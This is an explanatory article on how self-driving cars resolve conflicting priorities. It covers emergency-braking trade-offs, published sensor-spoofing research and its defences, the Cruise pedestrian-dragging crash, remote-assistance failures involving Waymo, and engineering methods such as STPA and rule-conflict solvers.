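False alarms did not cause all of those extra crashes. A car that stops hard for a real child can also get hit from behind, and there were far too few complaints to explain a 20% increase. The study covered early systems, and buyers who paid extra for them may have differed from other drivers.

The finding matters for later research too. Many studies of AEB compare crashes it should prevent with a control crash that it should not affect, and the usual control is being hit from behind. If AEB makes the control crash 20% more common, a study that measures a 52% reduction has overstated it. The true figure would be

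$$1 - (0.48 \times 1.2) \approx 42\%$$

### Can someone set off the brakes on purpose?

Emergency braking usually has the highest priority, which makes it an attractive target. An attacker who can fake one pedestrian can trigger it without breaking into the car's computers or faking any other input to the planner. Some designs even exempt the emergency stop from checking, as Spieker and colleagues did for good reasons.

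In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) fooled a Tesla Model X and a commercial driver-assistance camera made by Mobileye by projecting images of people and road signs in front of them. The Tesla slowed down for a projected pedestrian, although it also had a radar, which cannot detect a picture. The paper attributes this to a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by the camera alone was enough for the car to react. This is the "either sensor" rule from the earlier comparison, and its weakness is that an attacker has to fool only one sensor.

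An attacker can trick lidar in a similar way by sending it false laser returns. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made detectors report a vehicle that was not there in about 80% of attempts on average. In earlier simulations with Baidu's Apollo software, mostly the same researchers had made one car brake hard and kept another from moving off at a traffic light. These were laboratory and simulation results, and aiming at a lidar on a moving car is harder.

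Sensor fusion offers limited protection. If the car requires the camera and the lidar to agree, a crude fake in one of them fails. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, got around this check with false lidar returns that were consistent with a real object in the camera's view. The method worked to some degree against all eight perception systems they tested, including those that used fusion.

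Altered road signs have fooled research classifiers more reliably than commercial cars. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), stickers on a stop sign made a research classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on commercial cars. The attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but their overall success rate was much lower than earlier research implied. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to prevent detection in almost every frame. An attacker trying to add a false sign benefits from this memory, because fooling the system briefly may be enough.

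The obvious defence is to require more evidence before the car brakes, but this also delays braking for real people. Uber's one-second suppression was an extreme version, but even the fraction of a second that a persistence check adds can turn a near miss into a collision. Real pedestrians step into the road every day, whereas attacks on sensors are mostly confined to research papers, so delaying every emergency stop would probably injure more people than it protected.

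The better defences check different evidence from the same instant instead of waiting for more. A real car blocks laser pulses from reaching the road behind it, but a handful of false returns does not. When Sun and colleagues added a check for this, the attack's success rate fell from about 80% to 5.5%. Nassi and colleagues used small neural networks to examine the light, surface, depth and surroundings of each detected sign. This cut the success rate of projected fakes against seven sign detectors from between 81% and 99.7% to 0.01%. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes a convincing fake much harder to place and adds no delay. However, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers could still make real objects disappear from some of these lidars' data.

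A car can also brake moderately until a second check confirms the obstacle. This slightly lengthens the stopping distance in a real emergency, but it spares the driver behind from sudden hard braking when nothing is there.

None of this stops the easiest attacks. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and anyone can halt a driverless car by standing in front of it. The car is right to stay where it is, because the cone and the person are real.

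## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drive on with a pedestrian beneath it?

A driverless car that would normally stay stopped for a person in front of it may still drive on when the person is underneath. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet (six metres) with her trapped beneath it.

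A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian first and then fled. The Nissan and the empty robotaxi had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side, where the woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan struck her without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

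Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and Cruise blacked out parts of the technical report before releasing it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines and disputed some of Exponent's reasoning. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi itself hit the pedestrian.

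| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the far crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | about 15 | Predicted paths suggest that the Nissan may hit her |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | about 18 | Robotaxi's track of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
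| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | Robotaxi starts to move again |
| 3.8 | | A wheel slips |
| 5.8 | | Software detects a fault and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

### Nearly three seconds of warning

The robotaxi tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, its predictions were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared their predicted paths only with the robotaxi's path. Exponent found that it did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. Neither was heading for the robotaxi's lane, so the robotaxi kept speeding up.

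After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software classified her only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. When the robotaxi finally braked, it was responding to something occupying the road, not to the pedestrian it had been tracking for more than half a minute.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided touching her if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that same moment, 6.55 metres ahead, so meeting the deadline would have required an instant response. No computer manages that, but a quick one could have come close. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a command one-tenth of a second after the deadline gives an impact speed of

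$$\sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 8.2 \times 0.1} \approx 3.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 8 mph, which has less than a fifth of the energy of the actual impact. The car would also have stopped within a metre of first touching her. In the real crash, it travelled nearly two metres after contact before the wheel ran over her, so she might have escaped that too. Instead, the command came 0.53 seconds after she landed. A faster reaction would clearly have helped here.

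Anticipation would have helped more. If the robotaxi had braked lightly, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have slowed to about 8 mph by the time she landed. She would have been about 11 metres ahead, and the car could have taken another two seconds to respond and still stopped before reaching her. If the light braking had begun half a second later, the car would have had more than a second to respond.

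It is hard to accept Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the braking deadline. Its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her is better supported. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. Adding the two times overstates the problem slightly, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before impact, just in time. Most drivers would have been too late, and glare or the car's front pillar might have kept some from seeing the Nissan hit her.

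Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that a computer can predict a pedestrian's movements confidently enough to accelerate towards her, then excuses the computer's failure to react because a human could not have reacted either. The criticism is fair because Cruise was offering a car with sensors all round it and no distractions, which should do better than an ordinary driver on the parts of driving that depend on those advantages.

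His criticism of the acceleration is less clear-cut. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds when the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The rule requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, and the robotaxi correctly predicted that she would clear its lane. But she was then standing in live traffic a few feet away, and a slower approach would have left more room if she had turned and run back.

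The day after the crash, Cruise's staff privately described the idea that the car should have foreseen such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a similar collision in Dallas, where a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Designers can make a car slow down when somebody has just been hit beside it, even though they cannot list every way a person might be thrown.

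### Clearing the road came first

Once the robotaxi had hit her, a separate part of the software, the collision detection subsystem, determined the car's response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), that response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

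The software's response depended on where it recorded the impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, and ordered an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car to the edge of the road. The design allowed the car to drive up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to stop. The software's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person.

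There was a reasonable case for pulling over, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) away from moving traffic. Someone struck by the side of a car is also less likely to be under it. Koopman suspects that public pressure played a part, since Cruise had drawn heavy criticism that summer for stranded robotaxis that blocked streets, but the investigators did not establish this.

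The rule went wrong because the software had two locations wrong, one of which was the pedestrian's. The collision software worked out where an impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position, which depended on lidar. Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, although the front bumper had hit her.

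The software also misidentified the robotaxi's position on the road. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, so it was already where the pullover was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car still had to move.

Exponent says the root cause was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, and calls the map error a contributing factor. Cruise likewise said that the map error was not a leading cause. This ranking understates the map's role, because the dragging would not have happened without both errors. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recognised a frontal impact, and with a correct map it would apparently have satisfied the pullover rule without moving.

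The two errors made the robotaxi drive on only because a rule put clearing the road above finding out what the car had hit. The robotaxi could move unless it had identified a reason to stay. Koopman recommends the opposite default, that a car should not move until it knows the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. That default would have kept the robotaxi in place despite both errors, because its software had lost track of the pedestrian.

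Staying put would mean more cars blocking lanes after hitting a bin or a stray branch. Suppose driving on with someone underneath is a thousand times as bad as blocking a quiet street for ten minutes. The car should then stay put if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that someone is there. This car had just hit a presumed person that it could no longer detect, so the chance was far higher. The threshold would be higher on a motorway, because a stationary car is in much more danger there.

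### What the car failed to notice

The robotaxi had evidence that a pedestrian was beneath it. Its anti-lock brakes had activated as the wheel ran over her. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. As the car pulled forward, at up to 7.7 mph, her body resisted its motion and a wheel slipped.

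The dragging ended because a rear wheel slipped. It had turned by a different amount from the other wheels, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. Exponent says this triggered an immediate stop. Koopman points out that Cruise's own definition of that fault level specifies slowing gradually, and the car took three more seconds to come to rest. Firm braking from 7.7 mph takes half a second. A car that had recognised a person underneath it would presumably have braked much harder.

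Koopman concludes that "sensors and fast reactions only present the possibility of safety", and that the car must also classify and track what it senses. The restart strongly supports this. The cameras were recording her legs and the computer was responding within a fraction of a second, but the car still drove on because the software did not connect the bump, the legs and the pedestrian it had lost track of. His point applies less to the half-second before impact, when quicker braking could have reduced her injuries even if the software had not identified what was in the road.

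Most human drivers would have braked too late to avoid her, but Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman therefore argues that a safety driver in the robotaxi would probably have prevented the dragging. That seems likely even if the driver had been as distracted as Uber's operator in Tempe, because a bump under the wheels is hard to ignore.

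### Would a pause have changed the outcome?

The robotaxi stood still for 0.05 seconds before driving on. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote assistance, and the timing gives his argument some support. By his account, Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. If it had paused for slightly more than three seconds, they would have connected before it moved again.

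The exact time the remote staff connected is uncertain. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote the next morning that the car had moved before they connected, which could mean that they did so a few seconds later than Koopman thinks. In either case, a ten-second pause would have given them time to connect before the car moved.

It is harder to say whether the remote staff would have understood what they saw. In Cruise's internal interviews, one remote worker recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the robotaxi's bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one worker declined an interview and the other did not reply. The first account also fits poorly with Exponent's finding that the pedestrian was lying face down in the road. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team still classed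 it as a minor collision, apparently based on the remote staff's reports. If the remote staff thought the collision was minor, they might well have let the car pull over.

A pause therefore helps reliably only if the car stays where it is when no answer comes. If the robotaxi had waited ten seconds and then pulled over because nobody objected, a confused or busy remote worker could have let the dragging happen anyway. If it had needed confirmation that the road around and beneath it was clear, it would probably still have been there when the emergency services arrived, about eight minutes after the crash. Responders told the remote staff several times to keep the car where it was. Waiting would have blocked one lane of a street with a 25 mph limit, at half past nine at night.

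A longer wait would have achieved little without human involvement. The lidars would still have been unable to see under the car, the map would still have been wrong, and the software would still have failed to recognise her legs, so the car would have carried out the same pullover. The quick restart did not cause the wrong decision, but it left nobody time to correct it.

### The recall

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

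The crash suggests that the true rate was towards the worse end of that range, because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 40% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but 5% at one per 100 million. At these rates, the same fault would have caused between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

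Cruise's staff knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but they did not point this out to federal or state regulators. They relied on a video to show it, and the video kept cutting out. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had set out to mislead anyone.

Cruise paused driverless operations across the country two days later and on 2 November recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said the updated collision subsystem would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how the rule had changed. The update may have made the software better at locating an impact, or it may have made the car stay stopped in uncertain cases. The second change would protect more people, because it would also cover those the sensors no longer detected.

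There was little evidence from public roads of whether the fix worked. By the time NHTSA, the federal regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. The Cruise car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five, which somewhat supports the company's view that its cars usually responded to people in the road. The review provides much less evidence about what the cars did after hitting someone, which was the subject of the recall.

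Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem in May 2025. An e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into one of its stationary robotaxis and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox updated the software within two weeks. It also noted that its cars have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but an alert does not by itself hold a car still.

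## Does asking a human resolve the conflict?

Zoox's impact alert brings in remote staff after something has gone wrong. More often, a car contacts them because its software cannot interpret a scene with confidence. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to "phone-a-friend". The software and the human may then disagree, so the car also needs a rule for whose judgement to follow.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can give information but cannot drive, and that the lorry follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Waymo described a similar arrangement in its reply. Its cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, and the software usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

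The agent who takes the request can look through the car's cameras and check its other sensors. According to ABC15, the agent may get a multiple-choice question or give the car a path to follow. The car can reject this guidance. In one case Waymo described to Markey, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

After a collision, Waymo's software alerts remote staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not they confirm. Cruise's robotaxi also pulled over without waiting for a human. Waymo did not tell Markey how its cars check for a person underneath before moving.

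### Advice or driving?

In remote driving, a distant human steers and brakes, so the video they see has to be nearly live. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 mph, a car covers more than five metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. These delays matter much less when an agent is answering a question about a stationary car.

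Of the seven companies, only Tesla says its remote staff may take direct control of a car. Its letter limits this to a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares them to air traffic controllers, because the car checks their guidance against its own perception. That comparison is fair for steering, but Koopman's argument is stronger on priorities, because an agent who decides whether a rule applies can also determine whether the car moves.

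### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

That happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, about two months after Waymo had changed its software to keep cars stopped for school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road had no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

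Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus illegally, and none of them crashed.

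The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown the stop arms.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that the bus was not loading.

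The car's first decision was correct, and it only had to stay where it was. One wrong word from the agent overturned that decision because the software gave the agent's answer priority over the car's own caution. The car can refuse bad advice, but that apparently did not help. This safeguard works well when an agent suggests a path that runs into a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist itself. Here, the agent supplied a fact the car was unsure of, and the lane ahead was presumably clear. Once the software accepted that the signals were off, driving on was a reasonable decision.

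### What if both had to agree?

Waymo could instead have required the car and the agent to agree before the car moved. That would have kept the car stopped in Austin if its software still classified the signals as active.

The drawback appears when the car is the one mistaken. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars stop and ask agents about 1,000 school buses. The signals are on in 900 cases and off in the other 100, perhaps because the bus is parked, but the software rates "on" as more likely every time. The agents answer wrongly one time in 50.

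| Rule for driving on | Illegal passes | Needless waits |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answers "No" | 18 | 2 |
| Two agents independently answer "No" | 0.4 | 4 |
| Car and agent both judge the signals off | 0 | 100 |

The last rule prevents every illegal pass, but it also makes asking a human pointless, because no answer can make the car move. The car would sit behind a parked bus until the software changed its estimate or someone came to get it.

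A second agent looks like the better option. It would need to check only the "No" answers, which means 116 extra answers per 1,000 requests. But both agents would see the same video, so glare that misled one could mislead the other. If the second repeated 30% of the first one's mistakes, there would be about five illegal passes instead of 0.4, still far fewer than the 18 with one agent.

The software could also treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. If agents are wrong one time in 50, a "No" multiplies the odds that the signals are on by 0.02/0.98. A car that was 90% sure of the signals should still be about 16% sure after hearing "No":

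$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{0.18}{1.18} \approx 16\%$$

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay put. It should move on a single "No" from the agent only if it was less than about one-third sure that the bus was loading before it asked. This lets the agent help in doubtful cases without letting one mistake overrule strong evidence. However, Waymo would need to know how often its agents are wrong about school buses and how accurate its software's confidence estimates are.

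### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that they may go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait at the junction until an agent deals with the request.

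This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager told a city hearing the company had not cancelled trips sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

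Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by traffic and other routine conditions. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but confirms that the backlog of requests added to congestion.

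A rough model shows how a system that copes on an ordinary day can fail suddenly. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 2,200 cars elsewhere request help once an hour, they use about 37 of those, leaving 103 for San Francisco. Now suppose 800 cars there reach a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and request help each time. They would generate 267 requests a minute if none had to wait. Since the agents can answer only 103, the queue grows until each car spends nearly five minutes waiting at every dark signal. If the cars requested help at only one signal in three, demand would fall to 89 a minute and the long queue would disappear.

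The figures for request rates and answer times are invented, but the mechanism is general. Remote assistance can serve a large fleet with few people because cars usually need help at different times. In a power cut they need help at the same time, which is also when a stationary car does the most harm.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of that harm. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and were on hold for most of that time, including much of one 53-minute call. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

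Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure. He is right that Waymo could have called its cars in earlier. But the software also prioritized confirmation over clearing the junction, with no apparent limit on the wait. Waymo says it adopted that check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask humans for help less often. In the rough model, asking less often removes the queue. But humans then check less often whether the car has read the junction correctly, so the software has to be good enough to work without that check.

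Emergency crews need a separate route to a human. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds. At the March hearing, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

### How often do the humans get it wrong?

None of the seven companies disclosed an error rate for its remote staff in its letter to Markey. All seven refused to say how often their cars receive help. Waymo also withheld its exact ratio of agents to cars, but its totals imply roughly one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles.

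Waymo tracks whether its agents' answers are correct and how long they take. After a mistake, it withdraws the agent's certification until the agent has retrained. So it has at least some of the figures needed to decide how much weight an answer deserves, but it treats the details as trade secrets. Some of this can arguably stay private, since the number of requests alone is a poor measure of safety, and a car that asks often may just be cautious. Error rates bear more directly on safety, because a wrong answer can send a car past a school bus.

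Waymo said that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time, but waits could still be long on one bad evening. The published transmission delays are less informative because they exclude the time the human takes to respond. May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, reported typical delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds and later gave Markey's office a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

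### Could someone in the driver's seat do better?

A person in the car doesn't need a video link but still needs time to respond. Even an attentive operator in Tempe would have had only 2 to 4 seconds. In Schumann and colleagues' simulator study, people who were already driving needed about four seconds to respond to a drifting car. Some of that time passed before the danger was obvious, so not all of it was reaction time. But someone who has left the driving to software would probably take longer, because they also have to look up, understand the scene and take the controls. At 40 mph, a car travels about 70 metres in four seconds.

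If the driver's seat is empty, someone has to get in before they can take over the car. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. That is quick for moving a stranded car, but much too slow to correct one that is already driving past a school bus.

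## How can priority conflicts be found and removed?

Developers need to find a wrong priority before the car acts on it, because someone who first has to climb into the driver's seat can't stop a robotaxi from passing a school bus. They can look for one during design, then in the car's written rules, then in simulation, and again whenever the software changes.

### Harm when nothing has broken

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a brake controller losing power. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) gives the standard's definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. By Waymo's account, nothing malfunctioned in this sense when its cars drove past stopped school buses.

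ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard's targets as performance limits and foreseeable misuse. The standard's 2022 edition also covers mistakes and gaps in the specification, which include a wrong priority order.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) similarly separates functional safety from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault. Its examples of these hazards include missed detections, fog and errors by other road users, but not a bad ranking of priorities. A team that worked only from those examples could focus entirely on perception.

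Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that ISO 21448 suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding such hazards. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA for systems that can do harm even when every component works as intended. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which part of the system commands which. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, using the four categories set out in *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019). The table applies these categories to the command "move off to stop blocking a bus".

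| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The car gives it when it should not | It moves off while a school bus has its stop arm out |
| The car fails to give it | It stays put while the bus it is blocking stands on a level crossing |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It moves off as the stop arm folds back, before the last child reaches the kerb |
| For too long, or not long enough | It stops again after two metres, across a crosswalk |

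The analysts then work out how each unsafe command could come about. In the stop-arm case, the software might have classified the signals as off, or a remote agent might have told it they were off, as in Austin. Or it might have detected the signals but given priority to clearing the way, as in Waymo's recall. These causes need different repairs, but one constraint covers them all. The car must not move off to make way for another vehicle beside a stopped school bus unless it has strong evidence that the signals are off. A broader constraint, such as "never move off for a bus", would fail at the level crossing because it would leave a bus in the path of a train.

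The conflict in this example is easy to see in hindsight. A team that had never heard of the Atlanta incident would have had to think of school buses while reviewing a courtesy feature. STPA only makes that more likely, because it requires someone to ask when moving off would be wrong. Graubohm and colleagues discuss the method critically, apply it to an example, and propose additions to it. Their example shows that engineers can use STPA on an automated car, but it is weaker evidence than a count of faults found in a real one.

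### Searching the rules for contradictions

Once engineers have written the rules in logic, a program called a solver can search for situations in which no action satisfies all of them. Suppose the car must stay stopped if a school bus has its stop arm out ($B$), and must move if it is blocking a priority vehicle ($V$). When $B$ and $V$ are both true, the car cannot obey both rules.

| Stop arm out ($B$) | Blocking a priority vehicle ($V$) | Actions that obey both rules |
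|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stay or move |
| Yes | No | Stay |
| No | Yes | Move |
| Yes | Yes | None |

The solver looks for the bottom row. In general, it asks whether there is a situation $s$ in which every possible action $a$ breaks at least one of the rules $R_1$ to $R_n$:

$$\exists s\ \forall a:\ \neg\big(R_1(s,a) \wedge R_2(s,a) \wedge \dots \wedge R_n(s,a)\big)$$

Thirty yes-or-no facts about the road give more than a billion possible situations, but the solver does not have to check them one at a time. Once it finds that these two rules clash only when both $B$ and $V$ are true, it can skip three-quarters of the situations when checking that pair.

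Sensible rules can also leave a car with no permitted action, even when no two of them demand opposite things. For example, a car that has stopped on a level crossing behind a queue must not stay on the tracks, drive into the car ahead or cross the solid line beside it.

An exception removes the clash between $B$ and $V$. If the car must clear the way only when no stop arm is out, the solver finds an action for every row. But if engineers then add a rule to obey police officers, a new clash arises when an officer waves the car past the bus. Engineers therefore have to run the search again after every addition.

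Ranking the rules removes a contradiction even if the ranking is wrong. If the courtesy rule ranks above the stop-arm rule, the software can always choose an action, so a solver would pass the rule set as consistent, but the car would drive past the children. Engineers therefore need to search for conflicts with the ranking removed, then have a person approve which rule takes priority in each one.

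*Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes searching real traffic rules for conflicts using UPPAAL, a program that checks state machines with clocks. The paper treats driving regulations as prone to conflicts and concludes that no single global ranking can resolve them, because the right priority depends on the situation. This makes the human's job harder, because it is not enough to approve once which rule in each pair takes priority.

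Solvers can also account for what the car is physically able to do. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a test on a recorded motorway scene in which the planned path broke both the safe-distance rule and the speed limit. The solver proposed which conditions to change, a second program calculated where the car could go under the rules, and together they found a braking manoeuvre that obeyed both. The test shows that a solver can handle two rules at once on real traffic data, but it repaired one path and did not audit a rulebook. The method would not have helped with the Cruise crash either, because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong.

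### Searching for crashes in simulation

Simulation lets engineers test what the whole system does, including conflicts that nobody wrote down as rules. The difficulty is the number of cases. Each of $n$ rules can clash with $n-1$ others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

This is how 200 rules give the earlier figure of 19,900 pairs. They also make 1,313,400 groups of three. A Chinese proposal for testing compliance with traffic rules, which the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs summarises, has 398 evaluation criteria across 12 core driving tasks. If each criterion were a rule, there would be 79,003 pairs.

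Each pair also needs testing at different speeds, distances and light levels. Suppose 500 variants are enough and each takes ten seconds to simulate. A thousand computers would finish the 19,900 pairs in about 28 hours, but would take 76 days to finish the groups of three. It is therefore realistic to test every pair, but not every combination.

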